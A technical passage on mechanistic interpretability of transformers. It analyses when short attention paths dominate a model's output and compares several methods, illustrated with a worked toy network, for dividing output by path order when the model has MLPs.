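Suppose each of a model's $L$ layers adds a vector whose length is $g$ times its input's length, where the gain $g$ is a fraction. If the embedding has length 1, a path through $k$ layers contributes a vector of length $g^k$, and there are $\binom{L}{k}$ ways to choose the layers. The number of heads doesn't matter here because $g$ describes the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

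If all these vectors point in the same direction, their lengths add. Order $k$ then contributes $\binom{L}{k}g^k$ to a total length of $(1+g)^L$. If they point in unrelated directions, at right angles to one another, their squared lengths add instead. Order $k$ then contributes $\binom{L}{k}g^{2k}$ to a total squared length of $(1+g^2)^L$. A gain of 0.1 gives these shares:

| Layers | Same direction, orders 0 and 1 | Same direction, orders 0 to 2 | Unrelated directions, orders 0 and 1 |
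|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 12 | 70% | 91% | 99% |
| 48 | 6% | 18% | 92% |

With 48 layers and all path outputs pointing in the same direction, order 4 is the largest term and contributes 20% of the total. If the directions are unrelated, orders 0 and 1 together account for 92% of the output's squared length. Truncating after order 1 would still omit a part 29% as long as the full output.

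The gain $g$ matters as much as whether the terms line up. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, orders 0 and 1 keep only 8.5% of the squared length at 48 layers, even when the terms' directions are unrelated. As a rule of thumb, orders above 1 become important when $gL$ approaches 1 if the terms line up, or when $g\sqrt{L}$ does if they don't. For a gain of 0.1, this happens at about 10 layers if the terms line up and 100 if they don't.

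Terms can also cancel. If each of 48 layers removed a tenth of the stream instead of adding a tenth, the full output would be $0.9^{48}$, or about 0.006. Truncating at orders 0 to 4 would give 1, −3.8, 7.5, −9.8 and 9.6, none of which is close to the full output. No real model is likely to be this extreme, but Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads delete information. These heads mostly attend to the present token, and their OV matrices have large negative eigenvalues. A truncation can keep a piece of information but drop the longer path that later deletes it.

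Whether short paths dominate therefore depends on the gain of each layer and the alignment between the terms, as well as on depth. The repeated runs provide most of the data needed to measure both. The gain is the length of a layer's total output divided by the length of the stream it reads. Subtracting the final streams of successive runs gives each order's vector, and the cosines between these vectors measure their alignment. Repeating the comparison after the unembedding shows whether the alignment persists in the logits.

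### How normalization changes the gain

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studies gain and alignment in stacks of feedforward blocks, which are the MLP layers of a transformer. If $\rho$ is the cosine between a block's output and the stream it reads, the squared length of the stream grows by the factor

$$1+2\rho g+g^2 .$$

A cosine of 1 gives $(1+g)^2$, as in the single-direction case above, and a cosine of 0 gives $1+g^2$. With a gain of 0.1, even a cosine of 0.05 adds as much to the squared length as the $g^2$ term does.

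The path expansion in this work applies to the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. Each block contributes a factor $I+\beta J_\ell$, where the identity $I$ is the skip connection, $J_\ell$ is the block's Jacobian, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the block's output. Multiplying out the factors gives a sum of paths, which can be grouped by the number of blocks they pass through. An attention-only model with frozen patterns and scales is linear, so it equals its own Jacobian and the same algebra applies. The measurements may not carry over to such a model, because they come from feedforward blocks, most of them untrained.

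Everett calls the size of $\beta J_\ell$ relative to $I$ the branch-to-skip ratio. It acts as the gain, averaged over all input directions. A path of order $k$ multiplies $k$ of these ratios together, so halving the ratio divides an order-4 path by 16. In an untrained network of 48 blocks, the order-3 term was the largest at the usual scale, and the order-0 term was the largest when each block's output was divided by $\sqrt{48}$.

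The position of the normalization also affects this ratio. In Pre-Norm, which GPT-2 uses, each block normalizes its own input and adds its output to the unnormalized stream. The outputs stay about the same size while the stream grows, so later blocks have smaller gains. Post-Norm, used in the original transformer, keeps the gain constant by rescaling the stream after every addition.

Suppose the stream starts with length 1 and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Under Pre-Norm, the stream has length 5 after 24 layers, so the 25th layer has a gain of only 0.2. If the paths are also unrelated, the average path order over 48 layers, weighted by squared length, is about 3.5. Under Post-Norm, the gain stays at 1 and the average order is 24. Two models with the same number of layers, and therefore the same list of paths, can have a very different balance between short and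 long paths.

Everett finds the same contrast in much deeper untrained networks. At 384 blocks, the combined order-1 term was 14 times the size of the skip term under Post-Norm and 2.4 times its size under Pre-Norm. Adding layers to a Pre-Norm model increases the number of long paths but also weakens the layers they pass through, so a calculation that assumes a constant gain overstates the shift towards high orders.

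### How closely the terms line up

The calculation that assumes paths contribute in unrelated directions works well for untrained networks. Everett measured how much smaller the branch-to-skip ratio had to be in a deeper network to give the Jacobian the same effective rank, a measure of how many directions it transmits. The required ratio fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. It would have fallen in proportion to $1/L$ if the paths had added up in a single direction.

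Training makes the feedforward Jacobians of different GPT-2 blocks somewhat more similar. They were no more similar than random matrices when the weights were random, but after training the average cosine between two blocks was 0.18 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. The sums of the trained Jacobians were 1.78 and 2.23 times as large as they would have been for unrelated Jacobians of the same sizes. Perfect alignment would have given 3.26 and 4.59.

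These cosines look small, but their effect grows with depth. If $L$ equally large terms all have the same cosine $c$ with one another, their sum is

$$\sqrt{1+(L-1)c}$$

times as long as it would be with unrelated directions. For 12 layers and a cosine of 0.18 this gives 1.73, close to the measured 1.78. At 100 layers the same cosine would give 4.3. A model of that depth could rely much more on long paths than the unrelated-directions calculation predicts, unless its gains were correspondingly smaller. The trained GPT-2 models do pull in that direction: their streams grew faster than the untrained ones, mostly in the last few blocks, which reduces the gain there.

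The measurements show that alignment in a trained model can lie between the two easy cases, so it is unsafe to assume either one. None of this is a truncation result, however. The measurements leave out attention, use the Jacobian on a fixed prompt, and count every direction equally, including directions that hardly affect the logits.

Everett also gives a reason why training might favour models with strong short paths. On CIFAR-10, a simple image-classification benchmark, Pre-Norm networks trained successfully at every depth and weight scale tested. Deep Post-Norm networks with large initial weights fell to chance accuracy, at the same depths and weight scales where the effective rank of their Jacobians had collapsed before training. A network that starts with strong short paths can still learn longer ones. Neighbouring layers could learn to work together and gradually involve others, without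 a strong training signal passing through a long path.

### Why long paths might carry little information

A path can be worth ignoring even if its term is large. A term that adds the same vector to every position is of little use because it can't distinguish one part of the text from another. Dong and colleagues proved that attention layers tend towards this uniformity when nothing counteracts them.

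Let $X$ contain one vector per position, and let $r$ be the size of whatever remains after subtracting the best single vector shared by all positions. If the positions are identical, $r$ is zero and $X$ has rank one. The theorem covers a network with $L$ attention layers and $H$ heads per layer, without skip connections or MLPs. It assumes a limit $\beta$ on the strength of every head, defined as the size of its QK weights times the size of its OV weights. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the block scale above.) If queries and keys have $d$ dimensions, then

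$$r_L\le c^{(3^L-1)/2}\,r_0^{\,3^L},\qquad c=\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d}} .$$

For a single layer, the theorem gives $r_1\le c\,r_0^3$. With $c=1$ and a starting difference of 0.5, the bound falls to 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. With a starting difference of 2, the bound rises to 8 and then 512, so it doesn't guarantee collapse. In general, the theorem guarantees collapse only if $\sqrt{c}\,r_0$ is below 1. Dong and colleagues consider the bound pessimistic because they saw collapse well outside the range it covers.

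The cube comes from a head using the differences between positions three times, twice in the attention scores, through the queries and keys, and once in the values. When these differences are small, all positions have nearly the same attention pattern, so each receives nearly the same average. The averages differ only by a small difference in the patterns multiplied by a small difference in the values. The next layer then computes its patterns from vectors that are already more alike, which speeds up the collapse.

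When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, the vectors collapsed rapidly in all three. They caution that this doesn't show how the intact models behave, since removing the connections also gives the MLPs unfamiliar inputs. With skip connections, the direct path alone can preserve the differences between vectors at any depth, and Dong and colleagues' upper bound no longer implies a collapse.

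Dong and colleagues infer from the theorem that networks with skip connections rely heavily on short paths, but this doesn't quite follow. A long path in such a network uses attention patterns computed from streams that the skip connections have kept distinct, so the part of the argument that makes convergence accelerate doesn't apply. Repeated averaging can still make the positions more alike, but more slowly. According to Dong and colleagues, shrinking the differences between positions a thousandfold would take roughly a dozen steps at the ordinary rate, compared with two or three at the cubic rate.

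Some paths don't blur anything. If twelve heads in successive layers each attend to the previous token, the virtual attention head they form attends exactly twelve tokens back, and its output is as specific as a single head's. The cubic argument also assumes that every position can attend to the whole text. In a model that predicts the next token, the first position can attend only to itself, so the patterns of different positions can't all become the same.

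Everett cites later results that attention networks with layer normalization can settle into stable states of any rank, and that with skip connections, the outcome depends on the value and output weights. So the theorem explains why a long path might be uninformative, but it can't replace measuring the model in question.

### Testing paths of one length at a time

Dong and colleagues made such a measurement on three small tasks. All the models had six layers.

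| Task | Heads per layer | Accuracy using paths of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize random binary labels for the tokens of 500 sentences | 2 | above 0.8 |
| Put eight letters into alphabetical order | 2 | above 0.6 |
| Decide which of ten points lie on the corners of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all | 3 | above 0.65 |

Each model was trained normally, with all its paths. At test time, the outputs of a random sample of paths of one length were added up and normalized, and the resulting predictions were scored. This was repeated five times for several sample sizes. The direct path contained no useful information about the tasks, presumably because it can't combine information from different positions. Longer paths scored little better than chance. On the convex hull task, the gap between short and long paths was smaller, but the results for long paths varied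 a lot. The decline with path length also appeared in models of other sizes.

This is good evidence that short paths in these models can make useful predictions on their own. It is weaker evidence that truncation is safe, because the test never adds long paths to short ones. Long paths that predict no better than chance alone can still correct the short paths' errors. Suppose a model must give each of ten tokens one of two possible labels. Order 1 favors the right label by 3 on eight tokens and the wrong label by 1 on the other two. Order 2 favors the right label by 2 on those two tokens. On the remaining eight, it favors the right label by 0.5 on three and the wrong label by 0.5 on five. Alone, order 2 gets five of the ten labels right, which is chance, but adding it to order 1 raises accuracy from 80% to 100%.

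Sampling also covers the orders unequally. With six layers and two heads per layer, there are 12 paths of length 1 and 240 of length 4. A sample of ten paths from each order would include most of the length-1 paths but only about 4% of the length-4 paths. If useful long paths are rare, or if their errors cancel only when all the paths are summed, a sample can miss their benefit.

Normalizing the sum makes it impossible to tell from the accuracy how large the terms of each length were in the working model. Long paths can score well even if their outputs are tiny, so small size alone can't explain their poor scores. A high score for length-1 paths also doesn't show that they dominate the full output.

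The repeated-run algorithm would give the cumulative result for these models in eight passes per text, using every path. Measuring the effect of depth would also require varying the number of layers and checking whether the order-1 truncation's loss moves away from the full model's loss. Finding the same decline in models of several sizes doesn't measure that effect.

Dong and colleagues also plotted the number of paths of each length in several well-known architectures. They suggested that models with mostly long paths, such as GPT-3, might be less efficient. Path counts are a poor guide to efficiency, however, because splitting a head's OV matrix into two parts that share its attention pattern would create more long paths without changing any output, the layer's gain, or the loss of any truncated run.

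### Paths that help only in combination

Tiberi, Mignacco and colleagues (2024) show with a small example in *Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* that a path scoring at chance can improve a trained network's predictions. The network has to tell from 30 noisy observations whether a hidden two-state process switches state with probability 0.3 or 0.7. It has two layers with two heads each and no skip connections, so it has four paths.

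One path, designed to solve the task, reached about 94% accuracy alone. The other three used random attention weights, and each scored about 50%, which is chance level. When combined with the good path, two of these reduced the network's accuracy, and the third increased it by helping to filter out noise. Their individual scores did not predict which one would help.

The theory behind this example treats learning as a comparison between examples. A function called a kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and the network predicts similar labels for similar inputs. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, the kernel is

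$$K(x,x')=\frac{1}{H^L}\sum_{\pi,\pi'}U_{\pi\pi'}\,C_{\pi\pi'}(x,x').$$

Here $C_{\pi\pi'}$ compares what path $\pi$ extracts from $x$ with what path $\pi'$ extracts from $x'$, and $U_{\pi\pi'}$ is the overlap between the learned weights of the two paths. If the network is extremely wide compared with the number of training examples, all paths get equal weight and the terms for pairs of different paths vanish. In narrower networks, training can suppress a harmful path or use two paths jointly. With a width of 10, the example network nearly eliminated the two harmful paths and used the good path and the noise-filtering path jointly by giving them opposing weights.

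Tiberi and colleagues then used the overlaps to choose which heads to remove from a network trained by gradient descent. The network had two layers of four heads each and had to match an image to one of two labelled examples. Each head's score was the sum of the overlaps for all the paths through it. Removing the two lowest-scoring heads, which held a quarter of the parameters, barely reduced accuracy on the kind of images used in training and improved accuracy on pictures of clothing, which were not in the training data.

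The theory can't show whether short paths contribute more than long ones, because its model has no skip connections. Every path passes through every layer, so all the paths have the same order. The model also computes all its attention patterns from the original input, which rules out composition through queries and keys, and the theory takes the query and key weights as given. The theory is still relevant to truncation because it shows that paths of the same length can depend strongly on one another. An order's contribution is therefore best measured with the other paths present.

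### The case for virtual heads in deeper models

Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads matter more in larger models, partly because of how many there are. The number of virtual heads made from two heads grows with the square of the depth, and the number made from three grows with the cube. With 12 heads per layer, going from 2 layers to 48 increases the number of ordinary heads from 24 to 576, a factor of 24, and the number of two-head virtual heads from 144 to 162,432, a factor of 1,128.

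A simple calculation partly supports the idea that added layers shift the balance toward longer paths. With a gain of 0.1 per layer and all terms pointing in the same direction, order 2 is 5% as large as order 1 in a two-layer model and 2.35 times as large at 48 layers, a 47-fold increase. If the directions are unrelated, the ratio rises from 7% to 48%, only about a sevenfold increase. In a Pre-Norm model, the shrinking gains of later layers would reduce both increases.

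Their other reason was that two heads could together handle a task too small to need its own head, such as tracking a text's tense. Composition scores would probably miss such a pair. In a 768-dimensional stream, two heads that each use 64 directions equally and share just one of them would score 0.016, less than half the random baseline. The truncated runs would still measure the pair's effect on the loss.

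The number of virtual heads overstates what they can do, however, because they have no weights of their own. In the 48-layer model, each ordinary head belongs to 564 different two-head virtual heads. Training can change a virtual head only by changing at least one of its ordinary heads, which also changes that head's order-1 term and the other virtual heads that contain it. Most of the 162,432 pairs may therefore be side effects of heads that learned to do something else. These side effects can still add up, and if they are harmful, training tends to keep them small.

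One could test the speculation directly by training attention-only models with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers on the same text, with the same width and normalization. If virtual heads become more important with depth, the gap between the loss at order 1 and the full loss should widen. Recording the gains and alignments in the same runs would show whether the change comes from stronger layers, from terms that reinforce one another, or from the larger number of paths.

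## How to define path order when the model has MLPs

The MLPs in most language models multiply the vector at each position by a matrix, add a bias, apply a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiply the result by a second matrix. Freezing the attention patterns leaves that function nonlinear, so the model's output is no longer an exact sum over paths, and "the contribution of order 2" has no single meaning. Several replacement definitions exist, and they can give different values for the same model and text.

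### Where the expansion fails

The ReLU, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, is a simple nonlinear function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose two paths bring 1 and −2 to the same ReLU. Applying it to each separately would give $f(1)+f(-2)=1$, but the ReLU receives their sum, and $f(1-2)=0$. The proof that each truncated run adds one order relied on $F_h(a+b)=F_h(a)+F_h(b)$ at every step, so it fails at the first MLP.

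Nonlinear blocks such as MLPs don't split into a sum over paths. This is easy to overlook because the residual stream is a sum. Writing each block as a skip connection plus an MLP and multiplying out the brackets as before gives what looks like a sum over all paths through heads and MLPs. An informal online proposal for a "residual expansion" of whole transformers used this expansion, and its author withdrew the mathematics as incorrect after a reader pointed out the error.

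Even with MLPs, every block still reads the sum of the embedding and all earlier blocks' outputs. We can also redraw the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input, and then change one path at a time, but the tree's output is not the sum of its branches.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes $a+b-ab$. It has a direct path from each input, and a path from each input through a unit that multiplies the two. With $a=b=1$ the output is 1. Removing either path through the product sets the product to 0 and raises the output by 1, so each of these paths seems to contribute −1. The contributions measured by removing each of the four paths separately sum to $1+1-1-1=0$. Those measured by adding each path alone to an empty network sum to $1+1+0+0=2$, so neither total matches the output.

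### A small network for comparison

Consider a model with a one-token text and single numbers in place of vectors:

- The embedding is 4.
- One head multiplies the embedding by 0.5, so it adds 2 to the stream.
- One ReLU unit reads the stream, subtracts 3, and outputs the result if it is positive: $g(x)=\max(0,x-3)$.
- The unembedding changes nothing.

The unit receives 6 and adds 3, so the final value is $4+2+3=9$. The direct path contributes 4, and the path through the head alone contributes 2. We still have to divide the unit's 3 between the path from the embedding straight to the unit and the path that goes through the head first. Applying the unit to each input separately doesn't work, because $g(4)=1$ and $g(2)=0$, which leaves 2 of the 3 unassigned.

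The definition of order must also specify which blocks count. Counting only heads keeps the definition used for attention-only models, while counting MLPs as well makes the order the total number of heads and MLPs a path passes through. In the calculations below, only heads count unless otherwise stated.

### Stopping at each MLP

The simplest option is to treat every MLP output as a new source, like the embedding. Let $m_\ell$ be the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$, recorded in an ordinary run, and let $P_\ell$ be the sum of all paths through attention heads and skip connections from just after that MLP to the end of the model. With frozen patterns and normalization scales, the final stream is

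$$y=P_0x_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}P_\ell\,m_\ell .$$

This is exact, and each $P_\ell$ expands as it would in an attention-only model. The repeated-run algorithm needs only one extra hook, which replaces every MLP output with the recorded one. A path's order is now the number of heads it has passed through since the last MLP.

In the small network, order 0 gets $4+3=7$ and order 1 gets 2. But the 7 includes part of the head's effect, because without the head the unit would receive 4 and output 1 instead of 3. In a real model, a head might move a name to the last position, where an MLP turns it into a prediction. If that MLP writes directly to the logits, its whole output has order 0. A truncation at order 0 can therefore match the full model closely even if the model depends heavily on attention.

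One can also stop expanding at every block, including attention layers. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this version, which has one term for the embedding and one for each block, so the number of terms grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially. Each term is a direct effect, and all the composition is hidden inside the terms.

### Recomputing the MLPs in each truncated run

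Another option is to delay the head outputs by one run, as before, but let the MLPs compute their outputs normally from the stream they receive. In run 0 the head adds nothing, so the unit reads 4 and outputs 1, and the final value is 5. In run 1 the head adds its saved output of 2, so the unit reads 6 and outputs 3, and the final value is 9. Order 0 therefore contributes 5, and order 1 contributes the increase of 4.

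The earlier induction still works in a weaker form. An MLP doesn't move information between positions, so run $k$ uses only information that has passed through the values of at most $k$ heads. As before, run $L$ reproduces the full model, so the contributions of all orders sum to the full output.

This method loses the division into paths. Order 1's contribution of 4 is the head's own output of 2 plus an increase of 2 in the unit's output, and that increase depends on both the embedding and the head. The MLPs also read residual streams unlike those they received in training, which was also the objection to replacing dropped terms with zeros. Replacing the dropped terms with average head outputs should reduce this problem.

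### Linearizing each MLP at its current input

Near the input $x^*$ that an MLP receives in the ordinary run, a linear function approximates it well. If $J$ is the MLP's Jacobian at $x^*$, then

$$m(x^*)=J\,x^*+c,\qquad c=m(x^*)-J\,x^* .$$

Replacing the MLP with $Jx+c$ for this one text makes the model linear apart from constants. The repeated-run algorithm then works as it did without MLPs, except that every run also adds the constants $c$. For a ReLU network, $J$ depends only on which units are on, so linearizing means freezing those on/off states, much as we freeze attention patterns.

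In the small network, the unit is on, its slope is 1, and $c=-3$. The linear version divides the unit's output into 4 from the embedding, 2 from the head and −3 from the constant. If the constant counts as a source of order 0, order 0 contributes $4+4-3=5$ and order 1 contributes $2+2=4$. If the constant is listed separately, order 0 contributes 8, order 1 contributes 4 and the constant contributes −3. Both choices reproduce the output exactly, but order 0 looks much smaller under the first.

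These numbers match those from recomputing the unit, but only because the unit stays on when the head is missing. Suppose the embedding and the head each supplied 2. The unit's input would be 4 and its output 1. Without the head, its input would be 2 and its output 0, whereas the linear version gives $2-3=-1$, which no ReLU can produce. Freezing the state also ignores a path's contribution to switching a unit on, and it assigns zero to a path that keeps a unit off because the slope there is zero.

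A path's contribution under this method is a product of Jacobians. Liu and colleagues point out that their own measure reduces to such a product without the averaging over inputs. The expansion of small changes into exponentially many paths is exact for any smooth network. Chen, Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish it from an expansion of the output itself.

### Jet expansions

A Taylor polynomial approximates a function near a chosen point, called its centre, using the function's value and derivatives there. A jet is the operation that produces this polynomial for any centre. Chen, Xu and colleagues use jets to separate the parts of a sum that enters a nonlinear block. If the parts are $x_1,\dots,x_N$, their central formula can be written as

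$$f\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)=\sum_i w_i\,T^k_{x_i}+\delta,\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad\sum_i w_i=1 .$$

Here $T^k_{x_i}$ is the Taylor polynomial of degree $k$ centred on part $x_i$ and evaluated at the whole sum. We can choose the weights $w_i$ freely, and the remainder $\delta$ is the approximation error. The algorithm uses the terms from one block as the centres for the next, so the number of paths doubles at every block. Chen, Xu and colleagues treat each attention layer or MLP as one block, so GPT-2 Small has 24 blocks and about 17 million paths.

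A path's order is the number of blocks on it, whatever the degree $k$ of the jet that describes it. For example, a degree-2 jet can describe a path through a single block, and a degree-0 jet can describe a path through ten. Chen, Xu and colleagues extract bigram statistics by keeping only the paths that avoid attention. These paths have order 0 if we count only attention heads.

The calculation below for the small network uses degree 1 and equal weights. The ReLU has no derivative at its kink at 3, but neither centre is at that point.

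1. Centred on the embedding, the polynomial is $g(4)+1\times(6-4)=3$. Half of this is 1.5.
2. Centred on the head's output, both $g(2)$ and the slope are zero, so this term is 0.
3. The unit's actual output is 3, so the remainder is 1.5.

Order 0 gets $4+1.5=5.5$ and order 1 gets 2, leaving a remainder of 1.5 that belongs to neither. Putting all the weight on the embedding instead gives order 0 a total of 7 and removes the remainder, but 2 of the 3 units of output in that polynomial come from $6-4$, which is the head's contribution. A jet term of degree 1 or more therefore does not measure what its centre would do alone.

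Chen, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that jet expansions are not unique and recommend treating the degree and the choice of weights as settings of the method. One can fit the weights to minimize the remainder for each input. Raising the degree doesn't necessarily make the remainder vanish, because the centres stay a fixed distance from the full sum. They consider a jet expansion a way to rewrite the network as readable terms plus a remainder, rather than strictly an approximation. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need frozen patterns or a particular text, so one can evaluate a short path for every token in the vocabulary.

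### Integrating gradients from a baseline

Complete Path Contribution, the method with which Liu and colleagues add up each path's effect as the input moves away from a baseline, leaves no remainder. Let $x'$ be a baseline input and $x$ the actual one, and let $x(\alpha)=x'+\alpha(x-x')$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For a path $p$ through blocks $b_1,\dots,b_n$, the contribution to the final stream is

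$$C_p=\int_0^1 J_{b_n}(\alpha)\cdots J_{b_1}(\alpha)\,(x-x')\,d\alpha .$$

Each $J_b(\alpha)$ is the Jacobian of block $b$ when the network's input is $x(\alpha)$. At every step, the product measures how much a small change in the input affects the output along this path. By the chain rule, the contributions of all paths sum exactly to the difference between the outputs on $x$ and on the baseline.

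The sum of the contributions is meaningful for any group of paths, so the contribution of an order can be defined as the sum over all paths with that number of heads. Liu and colleagues group paths similarly in an image transformer, by whether they pass through a head or a skip connection in two chosen layers. If the attention patterns are not frozen, though, a head's Jacobian also includes the effect of the input on its attention, so the contribution is no longer limited to information carried by the values.

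In the small network with a baseline of 0, the embedding is $4\alpha$, the head adds $2\alpha$, and the unit's input is $6\alpha$. The unit switches on at $\alpha=0.5$, so its slope is 0 on the first half of the line and 1 on the second, which averages to 0.5. The path from the embedding to the unit gets $4\times0.5=2$, and the path through the head gets $2\times0.5=1$. Order 0 contributes 6 and order 1 contributes 3, with no remainder.

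The choice of baseline changes the unit's share of the output change, and Liu and colleagues describe it as a choice of which question to ask. If the embedding starts at 2 instead of 0, the unit starts at its threshold and stays on throughout. The output then rises from 3 to 9, and the unit accounts for 3 of the 6 instead of 3 of the 9.

They tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits by replacing a black baseline image with a gray, white or average one. The strongest paths were mostly the same, with overlap generally above 0.8. But on a few images nearly every path changed sign. On those images, the studied neuron's activation lay between its values on the two baselines, so it rose along one line and fell along the other. Language models have no obvious counterpart to a black image. For the sentence about Mary and John, a version with other names would be a more informative baseline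 than a vector of zeros, because the result would then show what changes with the names.

A computer has to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. For one class of images in the image transformer, the approximation error was 1.8% of the output difference with 128 steps and 0.2% with 512. The method linearizes the network at every step, so the repeated runs can give the total for each order without listing paths. For a twelve-layer model, 128 steps would take about 1,800 passes per text, compared with 14 for the attention-only procedure.

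### Tracing credit backwards

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, propose a cheaper method called Unpack. It starts with each component's direct effect on a chosen logit and repeatedly passes this credit back to earlier components until it reaches the embeddings. At an MLP, it first divides the credit among the units according to what each contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the components that supplied its input:

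$$\text{share}_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j},$$

where $r_i$ is what component $i$ contributed to the unit's input. The method leaves out biases.

The ReLU unit in the small network has a credit of 3 and receives 4 and 2, so the shares are 2 and 1. This matches the integrated result. Both methods use the slope of a straight line from zero to the unit's current output, whereas linearization uses the slope at the current input. For GPT-2's GELU, an input of 1 gives an output of 0.84, so the slope of the line from zero is 0.84, while the slope at the current input is 1.08. In a deeper network, integrated gradients and Unpack can also differ, because the inputs to later units don't usually change in a straight line as the embedding grows.

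The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a ReLU without a threshold receives 4 and −3, it outputs 1 and the shares are 4 and −3. Their magnitudes are several times larger than the output, and this can compound over many layers. Chen, van Stein and Plaat therefore keep the size of the denominator at or above $\beta\sum_j|r_j|$, with $\beta=0.8$. The denominator becomes 5.6 instead of 1, so the shares are 0.71 and −0.54. They sum to 0.18, so 82% of the credit is assigned to neither input.

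The amounts of credit depend heavily on $\beta$. On ten prompts of the task with two names, the average credit for the position of the correct name was −0.6% with $\beta=0$, 32.1% with $\beta=0.8$ and 42.2% with $\beta=2$. The correct name ranked above the other at every tested value from 0.2 upwards, so the method seems safer for ranking than for measuring how much an order contributes.

Unpack can also pass credit through a head's queries and keys, which most of the other methods ignore once they freeze the attention patterns. But the recommended version gives the queries, keys and values a third of the credit each. In the small network, the head's queries and keys can't affect anything because the text has only one token, yet the equal weights could still assign them two thirds of the head's credit. Anyone who bases path order on Unpack should say whether they count all three kinds of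 composition or only the steps through values.

### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate an MLP using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a way to trace circuits through these features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built on this method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to construct attribution graphs. They note that Elhage and colleagues had already discussed essentially the same treatment of MLPs.

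Each feature reads one direction of the residual stream. If the result is above a threshold, the feature becomes active and writes to other directions. Only attention and skip connections lie between one feature's output and a later feature's input, and with frozen patterns and scales these are linear. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and writes the vector $d_s$, and feature $t$ reads the direction $e_t$, the connection between them is

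$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,e_t^{T}P\,d_s ,$$

where $P$ is the sum over all paths through heads and skip connections from $s$ to $t$. Each connection, or edge, in the graph therefore contains a small attention-only expansion of its own.

If two features interact only through skip connections, the factor $e_t^Td_s$ is the same for every text. Connections through attention heads depend on the recorded attention patterns, so the resulting graphs remain specific to a prompt, as *DifFRACT* (2026) notes for an image-generating transformer.

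The edges into a feature add up to its input, apart from constants, but the threshold still makes its activation nonlinear. The replacement therefore keeps the nonlinearity but moves it into units that people can hope to interpret. To measure longer paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and multiply the results along the path. If a feature's only incoming edges are 4 and −3, they become 57% and 43%, even though they oppose each other. These influence scores can't be added up to recover a logit.

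Path length in such a graph also differs from path order, because it counts the edges between an embedding and a logit, and one edge can contain any number of heads. If the ReLU unit in the small network is its own feature, the direct edge from the embedding to the output contributes $4+2=6$, because it merges the direct path with the path through the head. The longer route through the feature contributes the other 3. Integrated gradients assigned the same numbers to orders 0 and 1, but here the longer route contains the ReLU unit instead of the head.

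Path length also depends on the transcoder. A per-layer transcoder approximates a single MLP, while each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can write to every later layer. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. On a prompt about capital cities, switching to a cross-layer transcoder reduced a path of length 7, made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, to features in layer 1. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, but the underlying model may carry out the removed steps one after another.

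Transcoders also make errors. The paper's largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The graph includes these errors as extra nodes with no inputs, so that its activations match the original model's on the prompt. A path traced back to an error node ends there, just as it would end at the MLP if we didn't trace paths through MLPs.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wanted to know which heads were responsible for each edge. There are too many chains of heads to check one by one, so they placed features in the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then crosses only one layer and involves at most one head at a time. This makes heads easy to count, but the edges through MLPs are no longer linear, and explanations of them may hold only for inputs very close to the original.

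### The same order under different definitions

The methods that divide the output by number of heads give these results for the small network, whose output is 9:

| Method | Order 0 | Order 1 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the ReLU unit | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Recompute the unit in each run | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Linearize, with the constant in order 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Jets of degree 1 with equal weights | 5.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
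| Integrated gradients from 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Unpack, with queries, keys and values combined | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Order 1 contributes between 2 and 4 for the same network and input. If the ReLU unit also counts toward the order, the path through the head and then the unit has order 2, and the constant from the linearization moves to order 1. Linearizing then gives 4, 3 and 2 for orders 0, 1 and 2, and integrated gradients give 4, 4 and 1. A statement such as "order 2 contributes 10%" is therefore incomplete without the method and the rule for counting.

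### Choosing a definition

Recomputing the MLPs in each truncated run is the most direct way to find out how much of a model's performance needs chains of heads. It gives the loss of a model in which information can pass through only a limited number of heads, and the same experiment works on models with or without MLPs. A comparison with the two-layer experiment should count only heads.

Stopping paths at each MLP works for narrower questions, such as which heads carry a particular MLP's output to the logits. The method is exact and takes little compute, but a high score at order 0 shouldn't count as evidence that attention matters little.

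Linearization is useful for explaining how the units that are on for one text combine to produce its output. It can mislead about the effect of deleting a path, because the deletion may switch units on or off. Integrated gradients, with one input as the baseline, are better for explaining why the output differs between two inputs. They are also the best choice here when the contributions of individual paths must add up exactly.

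Jets are useful for surveying what short paths would do across the whole vocabulary, as long as the results include the size of the remainder. Unpack quickly lists candidate routes, including routes through queries and keys, which one can then test by intervening on the model. Transcoder graphs are the most readable option for describing intermediate steps in words. Their path lengths are comparable only between graphs built with the same kind of transcoder, and they don't show how many heads the information passed through.

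## Whether short paths dominate in deep models with MLPs

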